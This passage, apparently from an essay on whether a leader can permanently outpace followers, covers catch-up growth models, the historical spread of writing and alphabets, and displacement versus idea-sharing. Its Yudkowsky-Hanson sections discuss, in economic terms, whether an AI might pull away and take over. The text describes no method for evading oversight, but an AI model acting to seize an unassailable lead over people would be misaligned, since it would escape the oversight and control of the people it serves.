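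This assumes that the same people can copy and invent at once. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that if each researcher has to choose, a follower does best to put everyone on copying until it reaches a certain level and everyone on inventing after that. Suppose copying and inventing are equally productive when the follower is at half the leader's level. If the leader has just as many researchers, equally good at inventing, the follower will reach half the leader's level by copying and stay there. It can then keep pace by inventing, but neither copying nor inventing lets it gain any further on the leader.

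### When the leader speeds up

If the leader's growth rate jumps from 2% to 50% a year while the follower still closes 5% of the gap each year, the follower's long-run level falls from 71% of the leader's to 5/55, or 9%. (These rates compound continuously, so at 50% the leader doubles about every 17 months.) Starting from 71%, the follower drops to 45% of the leader's level after one year, 30% after two and 13% after five.

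The follower still benefits, because having more to copy raises its own growth rate towards 50%. But to get back to 71%, it would have to close the gap at a rate of 125% a year, or roughly a tenth of it every month. In general, f has to rise in the same proportion as g to keep the gap where it was.

It is not obvious that f would rise. A commenter on Forethought's essay about one country outgrowing the world argued that leaking, spying and diffusion happen at an ordinary human pace, even when the leader's discoveries come faster. That seems right for steps that depend on people meeting, changing jobs or building factories. It seems less convincing where followers can use the same tools as the leader, since software that speeds up research might also help followers understand the leader's research faster.

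Followers would also have more reason to try to catch up. Nelson and Phelps showed that education, which raises f in their model, yields a higher return when technology is advancing faster. In the example, doubling f from 5% to 10% makes the follower 17% better off in the long run if the leader grows at 2%, but 83% better off if the leader grows at 50%.

### Six months behind

People often describe a lead as a length of time, such as six months. If the leader's level doubles at regular intervals, the level gap is

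2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

| The leader's level doubles every | Level gap with a six-month lag | Level gap with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Year | 1.4 | 4 |
| Four months | 2.8 | 64 |
| Month | 64 | About 17 million |

According to Forethought, countries have taken roughly thirty years to double their output in recent history. At that pace, a follower six months behind the leader produces only about 1% less. If the leader's output doubled every month, the follower would have to be within half a day of the leader to keep the gap at 1%.

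These ratios depend on what the "level" measures. A firm whose computers run 64 times as fast as a rival's will not usually earn 64 times as much, so a six-month lead can be a huge gap by one measure and a modest one by another. The time lag is the same by either measure, as long as both rise together.

The table also assumes that the lag stays fixed when the leader accelerates. Nelson and Phelps began with a fixed lag but found it unreasonable, because people should adopt new methods sooner when there is more to gain from them. In their model with a fixed f, faster growth by the leader shortens the follower's lag in years but lowers its level relative to the leader's. The follower at 71% of the leader's level is about 17 years behind when the leader grows at 2%. When the leader grows at 50%, the same follower ends up less than five years behind, but at only 9% of the leader's level.

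### Too far behind to copy

The equation dA/dt = f(T − A) gives growth rates that are too high for groups that are very far behind. With f at 5%, a follower at 1% of the leader's level would grow at almost 500% a year from copying alone, and no country has grown nearly that fast.

Benhabib and Spiegel therefore compared it with a logistic version, in which copying adds f(1 − A/T) to the follower's growth rate. Here f is the most that copying can add, so the same follower would gain slightly less than 5% a year. This version might be more realistic because the latest technology often needs skills and equipment that a poor country lacks.

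This small change makes permanent outpacing possible. If the most growth that copying can add, plus the growth from the follower's own inventions, is less than the leader's growth rate, the ratio A/T falls towards zero. Suppose the leader grows at 2%, copying can add at most 1% and the follower's inventions add 0.5%. The follower can then grow at most 1.5%, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's eventually doubles about every 140 years. If copying could add up to 5% instead, the follower would settle at 70% of the leader's level.

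Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the logistic one fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling among its adults in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of those fell further behind over the next 35 years.

This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the threshold was estimated from the same countries and years. Countries with very little schooling in 1960 also tended to have other problems, such as civil war or weak government, which could have held them back. But the result fits Abramovitz's view that catching up requires suitable education and institutions. It also suggests that countries can rise above the threshold. By 1995 the estimated threshold had increased to 1.95 years of schooling, and only Mali, Mozambique,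 Nepal and Niger were still below it.

The next table compares four followers that copy in different ways and invent nothing. All four are at 71% of the leader's level while the leader grows at 2%, so the level gap is 1.4. The leader's growth then rises to 50%.

| How the follower copies | Long-run level gap after the leader speeds up |
|---|---|
| Closes 5% of the gap a year at first, then 125% | 1.4 |
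| Always closes 5% of the gap a year | 11 |
| Always stays about 17 years behind | About 4,500 |
| Gains at most 7% a year from copying | Grows without limit |

For the last follower, the gap eventually doubles about every 19 months. Only this follower is permanently outpaced as defined here, although the distinction may matter little to a follower that is 4,500 times behind.

The four models look identical while the leader grows steadily at 2%, so we can't tell which one describes a real follower from its long-run gap under those conditions alone. Data on countries that started from very different levels help, as do periods when the leader's growth changed. But nobody has observed countries trying to copy a leader that grows at 50% a year, so any prediction about that case depends heavily on the choice of model.

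### Growth that feeds on itself

So far the leader's growth has been steady, or has jumped once. Under superexponential growth it keeps rising, and in a simple version a group's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the growth rate is kY, where Y is output and k is a constant, a group that starts with output Y0 has after t years

Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

The table sets k at 0.01. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

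| Year | Leader | Leader's growth rate | Follower | Follower's growth rate | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 0.67 | 0.67% | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.91% | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99% | 101 |

The follower always stays exactly 100 years behind the leader, reaching 1 in year 100, 2 in year 150 and 10 in year 190. The gap grows from 2 to 101 entirely because the leader reaches the steep part of the curve first.

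The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 100, so it must stop working before then. If the leader instead hit a ceiling at 100, the follower would reach the same ceiling a century later and the gap would disappear. Forethought accepts that a leader with no technology left to discover would lose its lead this way, unless it had already taken control of resources the others needed.

Contact between groups can reverse the result. Three followers of size 0.5 each that traded freely and shared everything would act like a single economy of size 1.5, which would grow faster than the leader from the start. A follower that copied the leader would also do better than the one in the table. But if it closed only a fixed 5% of the gap each year, it would still fall further behind as the leader's growth rate rose.

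The result also depends on growth speeding up as output rises. If both groups grew at the same steady rate, the gap would stay at 2. If growth slowed as they got larger, the gap would shrink. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts of explosive growth on these grounds. In the growth models it discusses, slightly diminishing returns to accumulated inputs eventually bring growth back to an ordinary pace, while slightly increasing returns send output towards infinity.

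There is some historical evidence for this kind of growth. Open Philanthropy noted that the human economy has grown faster as it has become larger. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a model of this kind probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and that there is less reason to expect a future growth explosion than people might suppose. Both sources concern the economy as a whole. Even if the world economy speeds up as it grows, a large country will not necessarily grow faster than a small one, because countries learn from each other.

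### What a private improvement is worth

A group's own improvements may do little for its lead if most of its progress comes from outside. Suppose a project makes a share s of the progress it uses, and then becomes m times as productive. The outside share, 1 − s, keeps arriving at the old pace, so the project's total progress, which started at 1, becomes

(1 − s) + sm = 1 + s(m − 1)

| Share of its progress the project makes itself | 1.5 times as productive | 10 times | 100 times |
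|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

The top left figure is the example Yudkowsky used in his debate with Hanson about Engelbart's team. A gain of 0.5% is easy to miss. Yudkowsky observed that companies and universities routinely hinder their own scientists in ways that reduce their potential by more than 10%. If everyone else advanced by 2% a year, the team would advance by 2.01% and would need about 7,000 years to get twice as far as the rest. A team that produced half of its progress itself would need about 140 years.

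A project that makes only 1% of the advances it uses might do better to sell its improvements than to keep them to itself. Suppose it invents a tool that makes researchers 10% more productive. Keeping the tool to itself would raise its progress by 0.1%, while selling it to everyone in the field would raise everyone's progress, including its own, by 10%. Keeping the tool makes sense only if the project cares more about being ahead than about how much progress it makes, or if it already does much of the field's work.

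But the share s does not stay fixed. A project that started with a share of 1% and became 100 times as productive has only doubled its progress, but it now makes half of that progress itself. Another hundredfold improvement would multiply its progress by about 50. Someone judging from the first improvement would badly underestimate the effect of the second.

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI might pull away depends on this. If the AI took over work that a project had left to outside engineers, s would rise as well as m.

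The formula is also too optimistic in assuming that more progress inside the project can make up for less outside. Often a project needs both. If half the time on every task were spent on the project's own work and half waiting for a supplier, even infinitely fast work inside the project would only double its speed.

Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines how far better ideas could replace compute-intensive experiments in AI research. It uses an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute machines for workers. If AI research were similar, software progress could never become more than about six times faster, however good the ideas. According to the essay, no good estimate exists for AI research itself, so the sixfold limit only illustrates how much a bottleneck can matter.

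### How a follower can overtake

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a follower can't overtake the leader because it only moves towards a level of technology that already exists. In the leapfrogging model by Brezis and colleagues, a low-wage country can overtake the leader by adopting a new technology that the leader ignores. Their equations show how good the technology must be at first for this to happen.

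In the model, two countries with equal workforces produce food and manufactured goods. They are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, output per worker rises with the country's total past production, though additional experience helps less and less. The leader makes all the manufactured goods and the follower grows food, so only the leader gains experience and its lead keeps widening.

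If people spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, wages in the leading country are μ/(1 − μ) times those in the other. With μ at 60%, they are 1.5 times as high. Suppose an experienced worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old technology. With a new technology, any beginner makes 80 units a day, but output can eventually reach 200.

A firm in the leading country would lose a fifth of its output per worker by switching, so it doesn't. In the follower country, a worker makes 80 units for two-thirds of the wage, so each unit costs 17% less than the leader's. Firms there start manufacturing, which creates demand for their workers and immediately cuts the leader's wage advantage from 50% to 25%. As the follower's workers gain experience, their output passes 100 units each and their country takes the lead.

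With these wages, the new technology has to start at between 67 and 100 units a day. Below 67, it would be too unproductive even for the follower, and above 100, the leader would adopt it too. A larger wage difference widens this range. If the leader's wages were three times the follower's, the follower could profitably adopt a technology that started at only 34.

Firms in the leading country may not adopt the new technology even if they know it will eventually outperform the old one. The model assumes that experience spreads freely within a country but not across borders, so each firm would like the others to go through the expensive early stage first, and none has a reason to start. Brezis and colleagues acknowledged that a government that saw the problem could pay firms to switch early.

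The model therefore makes the opposite assumption to Nelson and Phelps's about whether knowledge spreads. If the follower's experience leaked to the leader as quickly as it built up, the leader's firms could switch as soon as the new technology became better than the old one, and the leader might never be overtaken. Diffusion would then protect the leader as well as help followers catch up.

A single firm that controls its own technology can switch without waiting for others, but it may still be slow to do so because it already earns money from the old product and gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would. Economists have shown that a monopolist that knew exactly what research would produce would still innovate before its rivals. When the results are uncertain, it may put less effort into research than they do and keep collecting profits from the old product, even though it knows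 those profits will end.

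## The spread of writing

Writing spread from the very few societies that invented it on their own, and borrowers made some of the most useful improvements. The inventors had writing long before most other people did, and it seems like an invention that could give a group a permanent lead. People who can write can store more than anyone could remember, send instructions over long distances and learn from people who died before they were born, all of which should help them make further discoveries.

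### Where people invented writing

In *Diamond on the Origins of Writing*, an extract from his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, the geographer Jared Diamond accepts only two inventions of writing as indisputably independent. The Sumerians of southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, were writing shortly before 3000 BC, and people in southern Mexico by about 600 BC. Other accounts, such as Discover's *African Script Sheds Light on Evolution of Writing*, add Egypt and China.

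| Place | Earliest known writing | Evidence for independent invention | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesopotamia | Shortly before 3000 BC | Clay tablets from many stages of its development | Egyptian writing may be just as old |
| Egypt | 3300–3200 BC | Its signs look quite different from Sumerian ones | Egypt traded with Sumer |
| China | About 1300 BC | Unique signs, and no early writing known between China and the Indus Valley, 2,600 miles away | Other peoples had been writing for well over 1,000 years |
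| Mesoamerica | About 600 BC | No convincing sign of contact with Old World writers | None of much weight |

The Sumerian case is the best documented. For thousands of years, farmers in the region had kept accounts with small clay tokens that represented sheep or amounts of grain. Officials in the city of Uruk later scratched numbers and pictures of goods onto flat clay tablets. They also combined signs, such as a head and bread to mean "eat". Eventually, scribes began using signs for their sounds. The Sumerian words for "arrow" and "life" were both pronounced *ti*, so a scribe could write "life", which is hard to draw, with a picture of an arrow. Diamond estimates that the whole process took at least hundreds of years, and possibly thousands.

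Diamond suspected that the Egyptians had got the idea from Sumer, 800 miles away, because their writing seemed to appear almost fully formed around 3000 BC, even though Egypt's dry climate should have preserved any earlier attempts. But archaeologists have now dated signs from a royal tomb at Abydos to between 3300 and 3200 BC, about when the Sumerians were starting to write. The anthropologist D. K. Jordan points out in *Writing* (2017) that the Sumerians might therefore have got the idea from Egypt, although this would leave the tokens unexplained. The Abydos signs weaken Diamond's argument, but they do not prove that the Egyptians invented writing independently.

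Diamond also argued that more societies would have invented writing if it had not spread so quickly. Societies in ancient India, Crete and Ethiopia developed the kind of government that needs written records, but they learned about writing before they had time to invent it. If he is right, we can't infer that other societies were incapable of inventing writing just because few did.

Comparing Egypt with Mesoamerica gives a rough idea of how much contact matters. The Egyptians were writing within a few centuries of the Sumerians, while the Mesoamericans, who had no contact with either, started about 2,400 years later. Contact probably does not explain all of the difference, because large states with taxes to record also developed later in Mesoamerica.

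A single find can change the dates. The earliest dated Maya text that Diamond knew of was from AD 292, but archaeologists have since found painted Maya signs in Guatemala from about 300 BC. Easter Island may be another place where people invented writing independently. Its inhabitants carved wooden tablets with signs that nobody can now read, and some scholars think they got the idea of writing from European visitors in the eighteenth century. In 2024, a team led by Silvia Ferrara of the University of Bologna dated the wood of one tablet to about the fifteenth century, well before any European visited. But the carver may have used old wood, and the other three tablets the team tested were from the nineteenth century.

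### Copying a script or borrowing the idea

Diamond distinguished two ways writing spreads. In blueprint copying, people adopt an existing script in detail and change it where they need to. In idea diffusion, they learn little more than that writing is possible, and then work out their own script. Many cases fall in between. For example, the people of Meroë, in modern Sudan, used signs that looked vaguely Egyptian but had different meanings and sounds.

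Copying a script saves a lot of work, but the script may suit its original language better than the new one. In the fifteenth or fourteenth century BC, Mycenaean Greeks adapted a script from Crete to make Linear B. Most of its signs represented a consonant followed by a vowel. Many Greek words end in a consonant or have several consonants together, and scribes often left some of these consonants out. They wrote *pa-te* for both *pater* (father) and *pantes* (all). People who borrow only the idea of writing can design a script to fit their own language, but they have to solve many of the inventor's problems again.

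### How the alphabet changed hands

The alphabet is the most successful case of copying. Scientific American's *World’s Oldest Alphabet Found on an Ancient Clay Gift Tag* explains that alphabets usually have only 20 to 40 characters, while Egyptian and Mesopotamian scribes had to learn hundreds. The oldest alphabet that scholars agree on comes from the Sinai Peninsula, where speakers of a Semitic language related to Hebrew and Arabic worked near Egyptian turquoise mines. They used each Egyptian picture for the first sound of their own word for the object it showed. A picture of a house, *bet*, became the letter for *b*.

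| Alphabet | Earliest date | Years after the one before | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai | 1900–1800 BC | – | Egyptian pictures represent single consonants |
| Phoenician | About 1050 BC | 750–850 | 22 simpler letters, with a fixed direction of writing |
| Greek | 800–750 BC | 250–300 | Separate letters for vowels |
| Latin | 650–600 BC | 100–200 | A selection of Greek letters, altered to suit Latin |

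The intervals are only rough, because people may have used each alphabet for some time before making the oldest inscriptions that survive.

The Greeks improved the Phoenician alphabet because it did not quite fit their language. Its first letter, *aleph*, represented a catch in the throat that Greek did not use, so the Greeks used the letter for the vowel *a*. The Romans learned the alphabet mainly from the Etruscans, their neighbours in central Italy, whose language had no *g*. The Romans at first wrote C for both *k* and *g*, and in the third century BC they added a stroke to C to make G.

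Egyptian scribes had less reason to change. They already had about 24 signs for single consonants and could have written everything with those, but they kept hundreds of other signs. Like the leading firms in Brezis and colleagues' model, they had spent years mastering the old method and would have gained little at first from a new one. Religion and prestige probably also helped preserve the old signs.

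But an alphabet isn't better for every purpose. Jordan suspects that Chinese characters take longer to learn but may be quicker to read, although nobody has properly tested this. China led the world in many technologies for centuries while still using characters, so technological leadership can't have required an alphabet.

A find from northern Syria may move the alphabet's origin back by about 500 years. In 2004, archaeologists at Umm el-Marra found four finger-sized clay cylinders in a tomb from about 2400 BC. Glenn Schwartz, who helped lead the excavation, came to think the marks on them were letters. One cylinder may carry the name Silanu. Holes in the cylinders suggest that people tied them to goods as labels. Schwartz's first publications attracted little attention, partly because he was cautious about what the marks meant. He made the case more confidently at a conference in November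 2024.

Ferrara is convinced that the marks are an alphabet, and so is Christopher Rollston of George Washington University, who studied under Schwartz. Philippa Steele of the University of Cambridge is more doubtful. She told Scientific American that with so few signs, it is hard to rule out a chance resemblance to the Sinai letters. *Is this the world's oldest alphabet?* (Thorpe, 2026), in National Geographic, reports that Rollston expects agreement only if archaeologists find more inscriptions, preferably longer ones. I think Steele's caution is justified. If the marks are letters, people may have had an alphabet for well over 1,000 years before it became common, which would make it a very useful invention that spread slowly.

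### Sequoyah and the Vai script

Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith born in the 1770s in what is now Tennessee, is the clearest case of someone borrowing only the idea of writing. He could not read any language, but he saw that white Americans could communicate at a distance by making marks on paper, and in 1809 he set out to create a way to write Cherokee.

Sequoyah first tried making a sign for every word, but this required far too many signs. He then divided words into syllables and found that about 86 signs were enough. Many looked like English letters, but he gave them different sounds. The sign that looks like K, for instance, represents *tso*. Jordan says Sequoyah demonstrated a working version by 1812, but most accounts say he finished it in 1821. The Cherokee Nation officially adopted the script in 1825, and its newspaper began using it in February 1828.

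Even with the later date, Sequoyah alone did in about 12 years what had taken the Sumerians centuries. He had some advantages, since he could look at English letters and knew that other people used such marks to communicate. But his success suggests that merely knowing something is possible can save a follower a great deal of time, as it did for the British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser.

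The Vai people of Liberia got their own script soon afterwards. According to Discover, eight men devised it in 1833. The best known of them, Momolu Duwalu Bukele, said it had come to him in a dream, but he had also lived on the coast, where he could have seen people reading and writing. Tuchscherer and Hair (2014), in *Cherokee and West Africa*, examined whether the Cherokee script helped inspire it, since some migrants of Cherokee descent had moved from the United States to the Liberian coast. If it did, an idea that Sequoyah got from English speakers had crossed the Atlantic and helped inspire another script within about 12 years.

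Bukele and his supporters opened schools to teach the script. Like Sequoyah's, it had one sign for each syllable, and the learners already knew the language. Endangered Alphabets, a project that documents threatened scripts, reports that some scholars think literacy in parts of Vai country was higher than in many areas of Europe and the United States in the nineteenth century, though such comparisons can only be rough. The Vai were middlemen in trade between the coast and the interior, and could keep records and send written messages when their neighbours could not. But some of the neighbours later gained writing too. The anthropology magazine Sapiens says the Vai success inspired other groups in the region to create their own scripts, and counts at least 27 new scripts for West African languages since the 1830s.

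Catching up in writing did not protect the Cherokee from a much stronger neighbour. Georgia's state guard seized their printing press. According to Endangered Alphabets, about 7,000 militia and volunteers rounded up 13,000 Cherokee in 1838 and forced them to march a thousand miles west. Thousands died. The script survived, but many schools later punished children for speaking Cherokee, and both the language and the script declined.

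### What the first writers gained

The earliest writing had few uses and few users. About 90% of the tablets in the oldest known archives from Uruk are clerical records, such as those of payments, workers' rations and the distribution of crops. Myths and royal propaganda came later. The oldest surviving Chinese texts record questions that kings asked the gods, and Maya inscriptions deal mostly with kings and astronomy.

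Professional scribes did nearly all the writing. Diamond thought rulers preferred this because they wanted accurate records of the sheep people owed in taxes and didn't want the public to use writing to plot against them. This may explain why the Sumerians did not try harder to make their script easy to learn, but scribes also had their own reasons to keep the skill difficult. Neither rulers nor scribes kept control of writing everywhere. By about 1900 BC, Assyrian merchants trading in what is now Turkey were using the Mesopotamian script for business and family letters, and some seem to have written their letters themselves.

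The Sumerians' lead over their neighbours was short. People in Iran had a script of their own by about 3000 BC, and by about 2400 BC scribes in Syria were using Sumerian signs to write a local language. In about 2330 BC, Sargon of Akkad, whose people spoke a different language, conquered the cities of Sumer, and his officials used the Sumerian script to run his empire. Sumerian probably died out as an everyday language by about 1800 BC, but scribes kept using the script for almost 2,000 years after that.

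More distant peoples took much longer to catch up. Most of Europe had no writing until after 1000 BC, and many peoples had none until the last few centuries. But the Sumerians gained little from this long lead, because by then they no longer existed as a separate people. Being first may have made their cities richer and easier to govern, but it did not keep them independent.

### Where writing stopped or disappeared

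People wrote in Mesoamerica for about 2,000 years before the Spanish arrived, but we know of no writing of this kind in the Andes. The two regions had some contact, since metalworking seems to have reached western Mexico from South America by about AD 800, probably by sea. Jordan notes that people adopt an innovation only if they have a reason to, and that the benefits of writing were not always obvious to those who saw it.

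Andean officials may have had less need for writing because they already had khipus, knotted cords that recorded numbers. The type and position of each knot showed units, tens, hundreds and so on. The Inca government used khipus to track people, taxes and stores in an empire of perhaps ten million people. Some khipus may also have recorded names or stories, but nobody has yet shown that they could represent speech as fully as writing does. Still, they could meet most of the need for which the Sumerians had developed writing, since much early Sumerian writing was also accounting.

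Greece lost its writing system, Linear B, after the Mycenaean palaces fell in about 1200 BC. There is no evidence of writing on the Greek mainland for roughly the next 400 years, until the alphabet arrived. Scholars have worked out from differences in handwriting that about 75 scribes wrote the surviving Linear B tablets from the palace at Knossos, and about 40 wrote those from Pylos. The tablets are accounts, and a third of those from Knossos record sheep and wool.

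In Henrich's model, a population with few learners loses difficult skills because nobody copies them well enough. Linear B was instead vulnerable because almost everyone who could write it seems to have worked for the palaces. When those collapsed, nobody was left who needed scribes or paid to train them. The clay tablets survived only because fires baked them, so Greeks may also have written on materials that rotted. If they did, such writing did not continue long after the palaces fell. The alphabet had a better chance of surviving because traders, potters and poets used it too, so people had reasons to write even without a government job.

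### Did writing speed up everything else?

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how important writing was. In a June 2008 post in their collection, Yudkowsky distinguished ordinary inventions from improvements in the process of inventing. A better plough is an ordinary invention, while writing and science help people invent many other things. He called writing and science so powerful that they "structure the course of human history", although he thought they had changed the brain very little.

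Hanson treated this as a testable prediction. If Yudkowsky was right, human growth should have accelerated most when human culture began, and much less, though still noticeably, when people began to write and to think scientifically. The last three strong accelerations Hanson knew of came with the first humans, farming and industry, and they seemed to be of similar size. He thought it implausible that writing had caused the growth of farming societies, because few people could write and what they wrote "didn't help farming much". He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He also doubted that scientific thinking by itself caused the industrial revolution, and guessed that networks of specialists mattered more.

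The timing supports Hanson on farming, since people in the Middle East were growing crops about 6,000 years before anyone there could write. But Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his post, and that he had not been thinking of farming as a major innovation. In his account, farmers eventually produced a surplus of food, which tax collectors took and which supported cities full of specialists, who then invented writing. Writing could therefore be a result of farming and still speed up later discoveries.

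In November 2008, Yudkowsky also objected to measuring progress by population or economic growth. He imagined a new breed of wolf that uses 10% more energy each day but is 20% better at hunting. If the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves may replace the old ones while the total number of wolves falls. Similarly, a better weapon is an advance in knowledge but may leave fewer people alive. He wanted to measure how fast useful information accumulates, which may not show up as growth until much later.

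This objection is reasonable, but it makes his claim about writing much harder to test. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future improvement of this kind to cause a sudden acceleration if earlier ones had not caused the accelerations of the past. He later accepted that writing was one of the changes that came with farming, but still thought it unlikely to be the main cause. He considered specialisation a more promising explanation, though he was not sure of that either.

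Hanson seems right about the first few thousand years. A few dozen palace scribes who recorded wool were unlikely to speed up invention much, although good records may have helped officials manage land and labour. His argument is weaker for later periods, when far more people could read and authors wrote about medicine, machinery and mathematics. Iaria and colleagues' study of the First World War shows how much scientists had come to depend on reading one another's papers. Writing probably speeds up discovery most when many people can read and are free to share what they know, so a group that limits it to a few scribes gains a much smaller lead from it.

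## What happens when ideas cannot be shared

The Sumerians' neighbours could take up writing because one person can learn what another has worked out. Most animals can't pass on an improvement in this way. A wolf with a gene for better hearing can pass it to her pups, but the wolves in the next valley can't copy it. The gene becomes common only if her descendants multiply while the others die out. This is displacement, in which an innovation spreads because those who have it multiply at the expense of others. Displacement can make even a short lead permanent, because a group that has died out cannot catch up.

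Even a little copying greatly limits how far an innovation's first holders can outgrow everyone else. Suppose 1% of a population has an innovation that lets them leave 10% more descendants per generation than the others. If nobody else can learn it, the first holders' descendants make up half the population after about 48 generations and almost all of it after 100. If one in a thousand of the others learns it each generation and teaches their own children, the first holders' descendants eventually make up only about half the population. If one in a hundred learns it, they make up about a tenth. Everyone eventually has the innovation in all three cases, but only in the last does most of the population descend from people who initially lacked it.

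### Hanson's comparison of four transitions

Hanson applied this reasoning to the whole history of life in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post. An outside view forecasts an event from what happened in similar cases, while an inside view imagines in detail how the event might happen. Hanson thought people relied too much on inside views when they discussed advanced AI, so he looked for earlier events of the same kind. He found about four occasions when long, steady growth gave way to much faster growth, and argued that the groups that started them gained less each time. Kaj Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* gives his figures.

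| Transition | When it began | What the first group gained, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 600 million years ago | A probably tiny lineage came to dominate life's use of energy |
| Humans | About 2 million years ago | At most a few thousand individuals were the ancestors of everyone alive now |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali came from incoming farmers |
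| Industry | About 200 years ago | Western Europeans increased their share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5 |

Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and about 4% in 2008. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 were descended from the Western Europeans of 1500. Going from 18% to 50% would be a factor of 2.8, not the 2.5 he gave, but this error hardly affects his argument.

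Two of Hanson's three reasons for the decline concern information sharing and mutual dependence. When lineages cannot share information, a new insight shapes the future mainly by helping its holders displace others, and they displace fewer people as sharing improves. Groups that depend on each other also find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more on outsiders. Edinburgh, where Hanson placed the beginning of the industrial revolution, did not take over the world because cities and countries needed one another.

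His remaining reason is that a lead lasts fewer generations when the economy grows faster. Hanson supposed that others find similar innovations after some fixed number of economic doublings. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, also by Hanson, estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, about every 900 years when they farmed, and roughly every 20 years in recent decades. The table is based on the assumptions that a lead lasts for one doubling and that the first group grows 1% more than the others in each 25-year generation.

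| Economy | Generations per doubling | First group's gain on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 10,000 | It replaces almost everyone |
| Farming | 36 | 43% |
| Industry | Less than 1 | Less than 1% |

This probably exaggerates the decline, because a lead need not last a whole doubling. According to IEEE Spectrum, the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. If we take these as 3,000 and 300 years, the first farmers had 120 generations to multiply and the first industrial societies had 12. With the same 1% advantage, the farmers would have more than tripled their numbers relative to others, while the industrial societies would have gained about 13%. The gain still falls, but much less steeply.

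Hanson expected another transition, after which the economy would double every week to month. He concluded that it would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". But he accepted that one of his three reasons, the one based on generations, could fail if the length of a generation changed. A computer program that copied itself every hour would go through 168 generations in a week. He thought his other two reasons were more robust.

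### Genes that cross between species

Sharing between lineages is much older than human culture. In 1959, Japanese researchers showed that dysentery bacteria resistant to several drugs could pass their resistance to *E. coli*, a different species. The bacteria do this by transferring small loops of DNA called plasmids. A hospital can therefore have several resistant species even though only one of them evolved the resistance. Bacteria can use each other's genes partly because nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which works like the shared standards on Hanson's list.

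The ability to share innovations does not seem to have improved steadily over the history of life. Bacteria have probably been exchanging genes for billions of years. Animals do so far less often, so the lineages that evolved brains were worse at sharing innovations than the simpler organisms before them. Humans later began sharing innovations through culture.

A plasmid can carry a few genes between species if they are useful by themselves, but a brain depends on very many genes that together guide an animal's growth, so no worm could have acquired one by picking up a few of them. We would therefore expect simple, self-contained improvements to spread across species and complicated ones to spread mainly through the descendants of the organisms that have them.

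Even then, displacement may be far from complete. Multicellular bodies evolved separately in animals, plants, fungi and several kinds of algae, so the innovation was not confined to a single small lineage. Organisms with brains did not replace those without them, either. Bacteria still outweigh all animals many times over, and plants outweigh both. Organisms that live in different ways do not always compete for the same things. Hanson therefore also listed the number of available niches among the factors that decide how many competitors survive.

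Contact alone is not enough for ideas to spread, as chimpanzees show. They live near people in parts of Africa and have traditions of their own, such as cracking nuts with stones. Some captive chimpanzees have learned dozens of signs from human teachers. But no group of chimpanzees has taken up human culture and gone on improving it. If culture is the key human advantage, as Hanson argued, chimpanzees lack the ability they would need to copy our other advantages. This is an extreme case of low absorptive capacity, and exposing them to more human knowledge would not fix it.

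### Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals were much closer to us. They made sophisticated stone tools and had children with modern humans, so both genes and ideas could pass between the two groups. Yet they disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago.

Excavations at Tinshemet Cave in central Israel have added to the evidence that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* learned from each other. Aharon (2025) reports in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* that the two groups shared technology, ways of life and burial customs in the region between 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. They also used ochre, a red or yellow earth pigment, for decoration. The cave held several human burials, which the Hebrew University describes as the first from this period found in over fifty years. A researcher quoted by AFHU, an American organisation that supports the university, said both cooperation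 and competition had shaped the groups' interactions.

Groups with similar customs may have copied each other, inherited the customs from common ancestors, or arrived at them separately. Yossi Zaidner, who worked on the excavation, told IFLScience that the practices occur together only in the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean, and only during this period. That makes inheritance from distant ancestors less likely, because we would expect inherited practices to appear together elsewhere or earlier too.

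The individual practices are harder to trace. One is preparing a stone core and striking flakes from its edge towards the centre. *New insights into early MIS 5 lithic technological behavior in the Levant* (Prévost and Zaidner, 2020) notes that people used this method in East Africa about 300,000 years ago and in the Levant by 130,000 years ago, but that researchers disagree about whether the two versions share a source. Both Neanderthals and modern humans used ochre, and *Ochre and pigment use at Hohle Fels cave* (2018) leaves open whether the practice spread as people moved or arose independently. Sharing is a good explanation of the combination of practices at Tinshemet, but it isn't clear who learned what from whom.

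Whatever modern humans and Neanderthals shared did not determine which group would survive. Modern humans seem to have disappeared from the Levant for a time after this period, and Neanderthals lived there until modern humans returned. An observer 60,000 years ago might reasonably have thought that Neanderthals had outlasted modern humans.

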